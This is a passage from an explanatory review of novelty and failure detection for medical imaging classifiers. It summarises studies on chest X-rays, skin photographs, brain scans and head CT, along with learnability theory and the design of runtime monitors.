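The last two rows matter most to a hospital, because a laboratory normally records which organ a sample came from, so a simple rule could stop a colon slide. However, the ordinary and novel slides in those two tests came from different collections, so some of the separation may reflect differences in how laboratories prepared and scanned them. Gutbrod and colleagues found this problem in their tumour benchmark. The pancreatic cancer test is more reassuring because both groups came from the same collection.

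The comparison may also overstate ZIO's advantage. The team trained a small classifier on the embeddings to separate the two lung cancers, then applied the other detectors to that classifier. This step could discard information that doesn't help separate those two cancers. On the pancreatic slides, the nearest-neighbour method scored 80.9% after this step, whereas measuring similarity to a single example slide per cancer directly on the embeddings scored 94.0%. Nearest-neighbour distance on the original embeddings would have been a fairer comparison.

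Combining text and images protected ZIO against failures of either one. In one test, the ordinary slides had a stain that highlights particular proteins, and the novel ones were brain slides with the usual pink and purple stain. Text alone had an AUROC of 14.7%, meaning it usually ranked the novel slides as more familiar than the ordinary ones. Images alone and the combination both scored almost 100%. However, the result for images alone depended more on which slide served as the example. Over 30 random choices in the pancreatic test, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 7.2 points for images alone and 2.2 for the combination. The smaller variation is a practical advantage because a hospital would make that choice only once.

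## How well do detectors find diseases missing from training?

Novelty detectors do well when an image shows the wrong part of the body. In *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022), Mahalanobis distance separated other kinds of radiographs from chest radiographs with an average AUROC of 98.2%. A disease missing from training is much harder to detect when the image shows the expected organ. Detectors are also harder to evaluate on this task, because scans of the unseen disease often come from another hospital, and a detector can then score well by picking up differences in equipment.

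### Early tests on chest films

Cao and colleagues tested 16 detectors in 2020, in one of the first broad comparisons. For the chest X-ray test, they held back four findings from the classifier's training to serve as the unseen diseases. In each trial, they tuned the detectors on films with one of these findings and tested them on films with the other three. Half of the test films were novel, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. No detector was significantly more accurate than that across the repeated trials. The result was the same for side views from PadChest, although many detectors could reject unrelated images and badly prepared ones.

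This result is discouraging, and the test was fairly sound. The ordinary and novel films came from the same collection, so the detectors could not separate them by differences between hospitals, and nobody had tuned the detectors on the three findings used for testing.

The detector that did best across all the tests still failed on the unseen findings. It was one of the simplest, a classifier trained on the network's features to separate ordinary images from examples of novel ones. Cao and colleagues recommend it as the default, and suspect it did well because they trained it on several kinds of novel image at once.

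The test is partly artificial. An enlarged heart is new to this classifier only because the researchers removed films showing one from the training data. Chest films also often show several findings, so a film with a finding left out of training, such as a nodule, may also show one that was included, such as an effusion. A truly new disease could be easier or harder to detect than these four findings.

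### A challenge built on artificial anomalies

*MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) describes the first round of the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD). Teams received 800 brain MRI scans of healthy young adults and 550 abdominal CT scans, none with any apparent anomaly apart from common variations. They had to build software that scored how abnormal each new scan was. The organisers kept the test scans secret and ran the software themselves, because detectors tend to overfit when developers know which anomalies to expect.

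The organisers made most of the anomalies by altering normal scans. They added tumours, left out slices, blurred whole scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla. A few scans had real medical conditions. Altered scans come from the same source as unaltered ones, so differences between hospitals don't confound the results. But the overall ranking mostly reflects how well the entries detect artificial changes. Every entry's performance varied widely between kinds of anomaly, and Zimmerer and colleagues concluded that it was hard to recommend any of them for clinical practice.

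Later rounds gave more reason for caution. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) describes a method that uses only a histogram of each scan's brightness values, with no neural network, and came second in the 2022 ranking for whole scans. Its developers then rebuilt the winning entry and tested it on their own benchmark, which covers a wider range of changes. The rebuilt entry's AUROC on CT was only 56%. This is not neutral evidence, because the developers designed the benchmark and were comparing a rival's method with their own, but the drop is very large.

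Teams also tailored their methods to the challenge, which is a sensible way to win. The organisers supplied a few practice scans with a uniform sphere inserted as a toy anomaly, although few diseases look like one. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes an entry that first looks for the peak that a uniform object leaves in the brightness histogram. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) describes another entry, built on synthetic anomalies that the team created.

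### Rare skin conditions

Rare skin diseases are often missing from a classifier's training data. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used photographs from 17 clinical sites in California and Hawaii. In the larger collection their data came from, 26 common conditions made up about 80% of cases. The rest were spread across hundreds of rare conditions, many with too few examples to train a classifier.

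The team divided 199 rare conditions into separate groups of 68 for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing. Like the chest test, this design avoids both tuning the detector on the diseases it must find and comparing one hospital with another.

Their network has one output for each of the 26 common conditions and one for each of the 68 rare conditions in the training data. The novelty score is the sum of the rare probabilities, so a new rare condition can score high without looking like any particular one of the 68. For example, if 30 of the rare outputs get 2% each, the score is 60%. Part of the training loss penalizes errors in this total.

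| Method | Uses rare conditions in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 68.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 72.1% |
| One "other" class for all rare conditions | Yes | 75.6% |
| One class per rare condition | Yes | 79.4% |
| Five varied networks with one class per rare condition | Yes | 83.0% |

The AUROC rose as training included more rare conditions, from 73.1% with 17 to 77.4% with 34 and 79.4% with all 68. It was still rising slowly, so a larger collection might improve it further.

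Even the best version had an FPR@95 of 61%, which is a high error rate under either definition. The method also has to be part of the network's training, so a hospital could not add it to a deployed model. Roy and colleagues note that their figures may understate the method's performance, because in practice some of patients' rare conditions would be among those used in training.

### The OpenMIBOOD results

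Gutbrod and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons in 2025. OpenMIBOOD contains three benchmarks drawn from 14 datasets, and they used it to test 24 post-hoc methods. Each benchmark has its own classifier:

- The tumour classifier sorts small crops of microscope slides into dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and other tissue. The near-OOD images come from other types of tumour, some of them in dogs.
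- The surgery classifier recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. The near-OOD images show other instruments or other operations.
- The brain classifier separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people on MRI. The near-OOD images are MRI scans with strokes or gliomas (a type of brain tumour), and CT scans.

The table gives the near-OOD AUROC for seven of the methods.

| Method | Tumour | Surgery | Brain | Average |
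|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis ensemble (all layers) | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Residual | 65.8% | 77.0% | 96.7% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance (last hidden layer) | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

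Fifteen of the 24 methods averaged below 60%. Methods that use features did much better than those that use only logits or probabilities. The gap was widest on the brain scans, where feature-based methods averaged 92% and the others averaged 52%.

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. To catch 95% of the near-OOD images, ViM would have had to flag 7% of the ordinary brain scans, 55% of the ordinary surgical frames and 84% of the ordinary tumour images. (The paper's text describes this measure differently, but the published rates are all multiples of one over the number of ordinary test images, so they must be false-alarm rates.)

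The surgical benchmark concerns instruments rather than diseases, but it shows how badly confidence can mislead. On the robotic kidney operations described earlier, where the classifier was more confident in its grasper labels than it was on familiar videos, softmax had an AUROC of 35% and energy 14%. Both are below the 50% expected from chance, so reversing the scores would have given better detection.

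Far-OOD images were sometimes harder to detect too. ViM averaged 81% on the near-OOD surgical images but only 55% on the far-OOD ones, which were bowel polyps and eye operations. The classifier has a "no instrument" class, which is correct for nearly all the polyp images, and it assigned them to that class more confidently than it did familiar frames. The ordinary test frames also all came from a single operation. If that operation looked slightly different from those in training, its frames would seem somewhat novel, which would lower every detector's score.

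Gutbrod and colleagues also compared their results with an OpenOOD benchmark of everyday photographs, and the rankings nearly reversed. SCALE, a refinement of the energy score, averaged 81% on near-OOD photographs and 60% on near-OOD medical images. The Mahalanobis ensemble averaged 54% on the photographs. As a starting point for future work, the researchers suggest that medical images may vary less, so their features form tighter clusters and departures from them are easier to measure. A developer should not choose a detector for a hospital because it did well on everyday photographs.

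### Was it the disease or the scanner?

Much of the ensemble's 96.1% average comes from differences in equipment. The tumour benchmark shows how much, because its image groups differ from the ordinary ones in scanner only, tumour type only, or both. The table gives the ensemble's AUROC for each combination.

| | Same scanner and staining | Different scanner or staining |
|---|---|---|
| Same tumour type | (the ordinary images) | 98.6% and 99.8% |
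| Different tumour type | 71.5% and 73.8% | 99.0% to 99.7% |

The ensemble scored familiar tumours on a new scanner as far more novel than new tumours on a familiar scanner. When the scanner was new, making the tumour type new as well made almost no difference. To catch 95% of the images in the two groups where only the tumour type changed, the ensemble would have had to flag 84% and 87% of the ordinary images. ViM did worse still on these groups, with AUROCs of 62% and 51%.

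Gutbrod and colleagues also set the ensemble's layer weights using novel images from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, which a hospital could not do for a disease that nobody has seen yet. They tuned the other methods that have adjustable settings on the same images, but most of these methods have only one or two settings, so they probably gained less. Even with examples of the right tumours, the ensemble reached only 71.5% and 73.8% when the scanner stayed the same.

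The same doubt applies to the high scores on brain scans. ViM detected strokes with an AUROC of 98.2% and gliomas with 97.0%, but the stroke and glioma scans came from other research collections. Gutbrod and colleagues also held out the scans from one machine in the original collection. Those scans covered the same kinds of patient and the same diagnoses, yet ViM detected them with an AUROC of 97.6%. A detector that responded only to the source of a scan could therefore have produced all three results.

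This doesn't prove that ViM missed the strokes, since a scan can be novel in both its disease and its scanner. A fairer test would use stroke patients scanned on the machines that supplied the training data. The normalizing flow described in the previous section did little better than chance at detecting strokes.

### Medical vision-language models

Vision-language models compare an image with written descriptions, so they may have learned about far more diseases than a classifier with three labels. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested whether this helps. They gave each model two known classes and treated other diseases from the same dataset as novel:

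- For retinal photographs, the known classes were healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy, and the novel ones were macular degeneration and glaucoma.
- For chest images, the known classes were healthy lungs and pneumonia, and the novel one was COVID-19.
- For lung tissue, the known classes were benign tissue and adenocarcinoma, and the novel one was squamous cell carcinoma.

The simplest detector the team focused on, maximum concept matching, applies softmax to the similarities between the image and each class description and takes the highest probability. A low value marks the image as novel. The team also tried adding diagnostic criteria, lesion appearance and anatomy to the descriptions. A third approach, LoCoOp, learns the wording of the prompts from a few labelled ordinary images. The table gives the AUROC for unseen diseases, using the model the team chose for each field.

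| Method | Retina (FLAIR) | Chest (UniMed-CLIP) | Lung tissue (QuiltNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 53.9% | 53.7% | 55.9% |
| Detailed descriptions | 66.7% | 71.1% | 63.0% |
| LoCoOp | 72.6% | 74.5% | 55.6% |
| LoCoOp with detailed descriptions | 74.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% |

The models were barely better than guessing when given only class names. Each test had about 300 ordinary and 300 novel images, so chance can move an AUROC of 50% by four or five points. Detailed descriptions helped in every field and required no training. Combining them with LoCoOp gave the best results, and neither the descriptions nor LoCoOp used examples of the novel diseases.

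The same models could fail on images that should have been easy. When Ju and colleagues gave UniMed-CLIP everyday photographs, one version of the method had an AUROC of only 13%. They observed that some medical models put nearly all such photographs into a single class with high confidence.

Softmax can cause this because it discards the overall level of the similarities, just as it does with logits. If the method divides each similarity by 0.01 before applying softmax, an ordinary chest film with similarities of 0.42 and 0.40 gets a top probability of 88%. A holiday photograph with similarities of 0.10 and 0.05 gets 99%, so it scores as more familiar than the chest film even though it matches neither description. Even the best method for unseen chest diseases had an AUROC of 44% on everyday photographs. A hospital using that method would still need a separate filter for unrelated images.

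### Results when only the disease changes

Four of these studies include tests in which the ordinary and novel images come from the same source. These tests give the best available estimate of how well detectors find an unseen disease.

| Study | Unseen disease or finding | Softmax score | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Four chest findings | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
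| Roy and colleagues | 65 rare skin conditions | 72% | 83% |
| Gutbrod and colleagues | Two tumour types, same scanner | 60% and 54% | 72% and 74% |
| Ju and colleagues | Diseases of the retina, chest and lung tissue | 54% to 56% | 70% to 78% |

The best methods reached about 70% to 83% outside the chest test, well short of the 96% to 100% in the brain benchmark.

The figures in the last column also somewhat overstate how well these detectors would work in a hospital. Roy and colleagues needed dozens of other rare conditions for training, and Gutbrod and colleagues used examples of the same tumours they were testing. The highest score in a table of results is also partly due to luck, and a hospital has to choose a detector before it knows which disease will appear.

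Mahalanobis distance shows how hard that choice is. It scored 25 points higher than softmax on average in OpenMIBOOD but four points lower on the skin photographs. Roy and colleagues think it did worse on the photographs because some of their classes had too few cases to estimate the spread of 512 features. Another possible reason is that most of the OpenMIBOOD tests included equipment differences that the distance could detect, while the skin test did not.

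### Why no detector can find every new disease

Better methods might raise these figures, but there is a mathematical limit. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a conference paper from 2022, ask when a training method can be guaranteed to work. Let S be a set of n ordinary training scans, A(S) the detector that the method builds from them, and R its error rate on a mixture of ordinary and novel scans. Novelty detection is learnable if some method satisfies

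average of [R(A(S)) − lowest achievable R] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) falls to zero as n grows.

The average is over possible training sets, and the same ε(n) must hold for every kind of novelty considered. This means that, with enough ordinary scans, the detector must perform almost as well as the best possible detector, whichever new disease appears.

Fang and colleagues prove that no method can reliably find diseases missing from training if the novel scans could be of any kind. The main obstacle is that some scans with the new disease look just like ordinary ones. More data doesn't help. Suppose, for example, that ordinary scans fall equally into five visual types, A to E, and one of five new diseases is about to appear. Scans of the first disease all look like type A, those of the second like type B, and so on. Half of the scans to be judged will show the new disease.

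If developers knew that the first disease was coming, they would flag every type A film. This would catch all the novel films and wrongly flag a fifth of the ordinary ones, for a total error rate of 10%. But the training data contains only ordinary films, so it is identical whichever disease is coming, and the developers have to choose one rule for all five cases. If they flag only type A, the error rate is 10% for the first disease and 60% for each of the others, which averages 50%. Every other possible rule also averages 50% over the five diseases, including flagging nothing and flagging everything. A million more ordinary films would not change this, because they contain no information about which disease is coming.

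Fang and colleagues prove that learning to detect novel images can be impossible even when none of them looks exactly like an ordinary one. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, it is possible only if the number of different images is finite. In that case, a method could in principle see every ordinary image and reject everything else. The number of possible digital images is finite, but a 224 × 224 pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256 to the power of 50,176 possible versions, so memorising them is not practical.

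*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers these results too pessimistic. Fang and colleagues require one amount of training data to be enough for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri also study a weaker requirement, under which the amount needed can differ from case to case, and several of the impossible cases become possible. This seems closer to what a developer would want, since a disease whose scans look only slightly different from ordinary ones could take more data to detect. The example with five diseases remains impossible under the weaker requirement, because no amount of data is enough.

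Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data, which fits the good results on knees and hands. For images closer to the training data, a detector needs an assumption about where novel scans will lie. Mahalanobis distance works if a new disease moves a scan's features away from the known clusters. The skin method works if a new rare condition resembles other rare conditions more than it resembles common ones. Each assumption holds for only some diseases, and Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

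### Few tests in hospitals

All the tests so far used previously collected datasets. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, explains that such tests can overestimate reliability because hospitals work under time pressure, with incomplete information and varied equipment. It recommends prospective evaluation, in which researchers study new patients as they arrive. One form is silent deployment, where the software runs on every scan but clinicians do not see its output. For a novelty detector, this would show which scans it flags without affecting anyone's care. Published prospective tests of novelty detectors appear to be very rare.

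*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to testing how well detectors find unseen diseases in clinical use. The team ran a liver-outlining model, already deployed at their cancer centre, on routine scans from 500 patients, and three readers judged whether each outline needed major corrections. The study was retrospective, and it tested whether detectors could find bad outlines rather than unseen diseases, although large cysts and extensive metastases caused some of the failures.

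On the 400 patients in the internal test, softmax had an AUROC of 64% and energy had 55%. The best method measured how well the surfaces of outlines drawn by five versions of the network agreed, and it reached 97%. These estimates are rough because there were only 13 failures among these 400 patients and five among the other 100. The 95% confidence interval for softmax ran from 45% to 80%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

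Chest X-ray software deployed in hospitals has received unsuitable and unfamiliar films. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* describes a prospective evaluation in Moscow in late 2020, in which the software analysed 5,373 studies. The researchers later excluded 621 of them, or nearly 12%, because they showed a side view, a rotated patient or a different part of the body. Existing detectors should be able to catch many of these.

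*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a harder case. When a hospital in Phu Tho, Vietnam, began using the software, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.83 in the training setting to 0.65. Many of the abnormal films it missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training examples. Because these fractures were present in training, though rare, a nearest-neighbour detector with a small k might not have flagged them as novel. Silent deployment of a detector at a similar hospital would show how many such fractures it flags.

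## Does a novelty flag mean the model is wrong?

A novelty flag means that a scan looks unlike the reference scans. The model's answer for that scan may still be right, and its answer for an unflagged scan may be wrong. It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Is the scan unusual?
- Does whatever makes it unusual change the model's output?
- Is the output wrong?

Suppose an adult with pneumonia has a pacemaker, and the 2018 chest classifier's training data contained no pacemakers. The film is unusual, but if the classifier ignores the pacemaker, its output is the same as it would be without one, and probably right. A COVID-19 film is also unusual, but if the classifier ignores whatever distinguishes COVID-19 from bacterial pneumonia, it wrongly gives the same output as it would for a familiar film of bacterial pneumonia.

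### Errors on familiar scans

The table sorts some films by whether they are novel and whether the classifier gets them right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Novel film | Pneumonia on a film from the new detector, labelled pneumonia | Knee film, labelled pneumonia |
| Familiar film | Large effusion on an ordinary adult film, labelled effusion | Small effusion on an ordinary adult film, labelled normal |

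A perfect novelty detector would flag both films in the top row and neither in the bottom row. It would therefore cast doubt on a correct answer and fail to flag the film with the small effusion.

Errors on familiar scans are common even with good software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of software that detects bleeding inside the skull on head CT, found a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. Among 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have a haemorrhage, software with that accuracy would miss about 8 haemorrhages and raise about 40 false alarms. A novelty detector would not flag most of those 48 scans.

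In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They used everyday photographs and pictures of house numbers, and could simulate the detector because they knew which images were novel. In 18 tests with unseen classes, it caught a median of under 93% of the errors.

Even that figure is higher than a hospital should expect, because each test included a whole dataset of novel images, all of which the classifier was bound to get wrong. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of familiar images and on every novel one. If 1,000 of 2,000 images are novel, a perfect novelty detector catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. If only three of 1,000 images are novel, it catches three of about 53 errors, or 6%.

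### Changing only what the classifier ignores

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (October 2026) made scans look unusual without changing the classifier's output. They took two public chest X-ray classifiers, which each compute 1,024 features per film, and altered those features directly.

The method relies on the formula for the logits, z = Wᵀh + b. If a change δ satisfies Wᵀδ = 0, then adding it to the features h leaves every logit as it was. To build such a change, the team started with a direction v and removed the part that the final layer uses:

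v_null = v − W(WᵀW)⁺Wᵀv,

where ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which works even when an ordinary inverse does not exist. For example, suppose a model has two features and one logit, which is their sum. Starting from v = (3, 1), the formula gives (1, −1). Adding this to a scan with the features (5, 2) gives (6, 1), and the logit is 7 both times.

Real classifiers allow far more such changes. These two each had 18 outputs, seven of them effectively switched off, so 1,013 of the 1,024 independent directions had no effect on any output. The team took the direction in which ordinary films varied most, removed the part that affected the outputs, and added the result to every film at three strengths. In all six combinations of classifier and strength, the outputs changed only by rounding error, about 4 parts in 100 trillion.

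Two drift monitors then compared 200 films with 200 others, using an approximate version of MMD. One monitor used the features, reduced to 64 combinations, and the other used the logits for five findings. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six cases and the logit monitor in none. Both results were correct, since the features had changed and the logits had not. But the feature monitor can miss feature changes too. When the team moved the features in an ignored direction that the 64 combinations did not cover, the monitor raised no alarm in any of six cases.

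The team also altered the images themselves, applying ten types of change, such as brightness, blur, rotation and noise, at three strengths each. Across both classifiers, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. On unaltered films, each monitor raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of tests, so a looser threshold doesn't explain the gap. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that could not affect the five logits.

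### Which alarms predicted harm

Badea and colleagues measured harm mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). A higher score is worse. They tested whether nine monitoring measures could predict how much each alteration would raise the score. For each measure, they fitted a simple formula on nine types of alteration with one classifier, then tested it on the tenth type with the other classifier.

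The shift in the model's average probabilities predicted harm best. Its typical error was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average harm seen during fitting. Three measures based on outputs beat both this baseline and another that used only the strength of the alteration. Neither feature measure did, although the feature monitor had detected nearly every alteration.

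The ranking changed when the team measured harm by losses in the classifier's AUROC and F1 score. The MMD between features became the best predictor, while the shift in average probabilities did worse than the baseline, with errors 63% and 74% larger.

A change in the images can make a model's probabilities less accurate without changing how it ranks patients. Suppose a healthy patient gets a probability of 0.2 and a sick one gets 0.6, so the Brier score is 0.10. If brighter images add 0.3 to both probabilities, the Brier score rises to 0.13, but the sick patient still ranks higher and the AUROC stays at 100%. A hospital therefore has to decide what it means by harm before it chooses a monitor. The Brier score is relevant if staff use the probabilities themselves, but ranking matters more if they only use the model to decide which scans to read first.

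The harm results need caution because both classifiers failed the study's own quality test. The protocol required an average AUROC of at least 75%, but they reached 73.3% and 71.4%. The protocol had no rule for what to do if both failed, so the team kept them, disclosed the decision and limited its claims to what the monitors measure. The six-case result follows from algebra and doesn't depend on accuracy, but the ranking of harm predictors might differ for better classifiers. The alterations were also artificial, so none of them reproduces a real change at a hospital.

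In a follow-up with two other networks, whose AUROCs were 76.5% and 77.2%, the feature monitor again raised alarms in all six cases with unchanged outputs, and the logit monitor again raised none. In the reverse test, the team added a constant to every logit. The logit monitor raised alarms in all four cases with the larger constants, while the feature monitor raised none in any of the six cases. The feature monitor is therefore not simply more sensitive than the logit monitor.

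### What carries over to a single scan

All of these alarms apply to batches of 200 films, so the 97% and 52% are not the rates at which a detector would flag individual scans. The harm predictions also apply to a whole set of films.

If one scan's features move in a direction that has zero weight in the final layer, its Mahalanobis distance can rise sharply while its logits stay the same. A high feature score on a single scan therefore does not prove that the model's output has changed.

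But an unchanged output can still be wrong. Badea and colleagues altered the features of existing films, so the correct labels stayed the same, whereas a new disease changes the correct label. If the disease shows only in feature directions that the classifier ignores, a feature score might flag it, but a logit score cannot.

### Does novelty detection answer the wrong question?

Two groups of researchers have argued that the field is asking the wrong question, but they disagree about which question is right.

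Li and colleagues accept the goal of detecting novelty but object to the usual methods. Distance scores reflect how unusual a scan's features are, and confidence scores reflect uncertainty about its label, but neither measures the probability that the scan comes from a different distribution. Ensembles have the same problem. As ordinary training data grows, the plausible versions of a network converge and their predictions stop differing, even though novel scans still occur.

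They extend the argument to generative models, which estimate how probable a scan is among ordinary ones. The probability that a scan is novel also depends on what novel scans look like. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in ordinary scans and 2 in novel ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A perfect model of the ordinary scans rates −2 and +2 as equally novel, although novel scans almost never have a value of −2. The model's AUROC is about 86%, while ranking scans by the measurement itself gives 92%. But to choose the better ranking, a developer has to know whether novel scans have higher or lower values than ordinary ones.

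Li and colleagues also point out that training a model to detect a change can conflict with keeping it accurate after the change. A hospital would rather have a classifier that correctly classifies films from a new scanner than one that flags them. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images, made one classifier of everyday photographs over 10% less accurate on altered images of known classes.

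Guérin and colleagues object to novelty detection as a goal. They argue that a monitor should instead flag inputs outside the model's scope, which they define as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct. On this view, novelty is only a rough and vague substitute for error. When they brightened photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. It is not obvious at which step the photographs become novel, but it is clear whether the classifier's answer for each one is right.

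The best detector for finding novel images may not be the best for finding the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in 54 settings and got different rankings for the two goals. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that none of seven detectors of unseen classes could reject a large share of those classes without also rejecting many altered photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

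### When a correct answer is luck

The best reply to Guérin and colleagues is that a correct answer on a novel scan may be luck. Suppose the adult chest classifier calls every small child's film normal, and 90 of the next 100 children are healthy. It is right 90% of the time and misses all ten sick children. The 90 healthy children's films are within the model's scope as defined, but nobody should rely on its answers for them.

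As Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) explain in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, an accuracy estimate from test data holds for new data only if both come from the same distribution. Otherwise, without further assumptions, the error rate could be anything. They conclude that a reliable system should first check whether it can process an input and only then use the model's answer. Yang and colleagues likewise describe out-of-distribution inputs as those for which the model should not make a prediction.

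*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) recommends applying this principle inside the network by discarding a prediction if the internal features that normally support it are absent, even when the output looks confident. A chest classifier that reports an effusion without the features it normally uses to find fluid would fail this test, whether or not the patient has an effusion.

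Judging monitors only by errors also has a practical problem. Developers can count errors only on scans they have already labelled, which cannot include a disease that has yet to appear. Error-based tests may therefore favour monitors that are good at catching familiar mistakes.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin co-wrote, treats the two goals as complementary. Its framework, tested on runway detection for aircraft, has separate monitors for intended operating conditions, novel inputs and likely model errors. In a hospital, a rule on patient age could enforce the intended use, a novelty detector could look for unfamiliar scans, and a third monitor could look for probable model errors.

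### Predicting errors directly

Selective prediction is the usual way to look for probable mistakes. The model makes a prediction only when a confidence score is high enough, and a person reads the other scans. Coverage is the share of scans that get a prediction, and risk is the model's error rate on those scans. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes.

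Suppose a model reads five films. In order from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Films answered | Coverage | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

The average of the five risks, about 20%, approximates the area under the curve. If the confidence score had ranked both errors last, the area would be 13%. The area can't reach zero unless the model makes no errors, so it depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the confidence score.

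The model's answer on the third film is wrong but highly confident, which Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call a silent failure in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. They compared nine confidence scores on chest X-rays, skin photographs, CT scans of lung nodules and microscope images of cells. For plain softmax on chest X-rays, the area under the curve was 15.3% on films like those in training, 18.6% after artificial changes such as blur and noise, and 23.1% on films from a source not in the training data.

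On the skin photographs, reliability fell sharply for types of lesion missing from training. The area was 0.5% on familiar images and 0.8% on images from a new clinic, but 49.3% on the missing types. Those lesions were still either benign or malignant, so the classifier could have labelled them correctly. None of the nine scores brought the area below 45%.

Averaging softmax over several runs with Monte Carlo dropout gave the best results overall, but only by a small margin. Other scores were inconsistent. One beat all the others on skin images from a New York hospital but did poorly on those from Barcelona. Bungert and colleagues concluded that no score prevented silent failures reliably enough for clinical use.

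The plain softmax score is surprisingly hard to beat at detecting a classifier's errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced score beat it consistently across medical datasets, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found it the best overall in a wider comparison. Softmax is a weak novelty detector, partly because it flags familiar films on the border between two diagnoses, but flagging those films helps it detect errors because a classifier tends to get them wrong.

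### Five networks that check a commercial product

Softmax scores are unavailable if a product returns only "haemorrhage" or "no haemorrhage". In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe a check that needs only that answer. The Stanford team's ensembled monitoring model consists of five networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 public head CT studies to detect haemorrhages. Each network analyses the same scan as the product and gives its own yes or no. The percentage of networks that agree with the product indicates how far to trust the product's answer.

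The team tested this on 2,919 head CT studies from its own institution, using a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Networks that agreed with the product | Product right | Product wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| Fewer than five | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The product was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one network disagreed. But 138 of its 592 errors (23%) were silent failures, in which all five networks made the same mistake. Most involved very small haemorrhages or features that resembled a haemorrhage.

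The study's more detailed counts imply that 117 of those 138 errors were missed haemorrhages. Neither the product nor any of the five networks found a haemorrhage in 964 scans, but 12% of those scans had one. That percentage is high partly because 45% of the test patients had a haemorrhage. At a prevalence of 15%, it would be about 3%. The product missed about 40% of the haemorrhages in this test, far more than expected from the meta-analysis, so there were many errors for a monitor to find.

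The team chose different thresholds for the two answers. If the product reported a haemorrhage, its answer counted as low-confidence when 40% or fewer of the five networks agreed with it. If it reported none, its answer did so only when all five disagreed. The next table shows the relative gain in accuracy if radiologists reviewed every low-confidence answer and corrected every error, along with the share of unnecessary reviews.

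| Prevalence | Gain, positive answers | Unnecessary reviews, positive answers | Gain, negative answers | Unnecessary reviews, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When haemorrhages are rare, a larger share of the product's positive answers are false alarms, so checking them is useful. Checking its negative answers then mostly wastes time, because nearly all of them are right. A hospital might therefore need different thresholds for its emergency department and its outpatient clinic.

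A hospital can build such a monitor without the vendor's help, but it needs labelled scans for each task. In this paper, the benefit of extra training data levelled off at around 10,000 studies, and four or five networks were enough.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues warn that unanimous mistakes could give clinicians false confidence. A novelty detector would probably catch few of them, because small haemorrhages are familiar. Agreement also doesn't rule out novelty. Five networks trained only on adult scans could all misread a baby's scan in the same way, and the monitor would show full agreement.

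## How are alarm limits set for single scans and for the stream?

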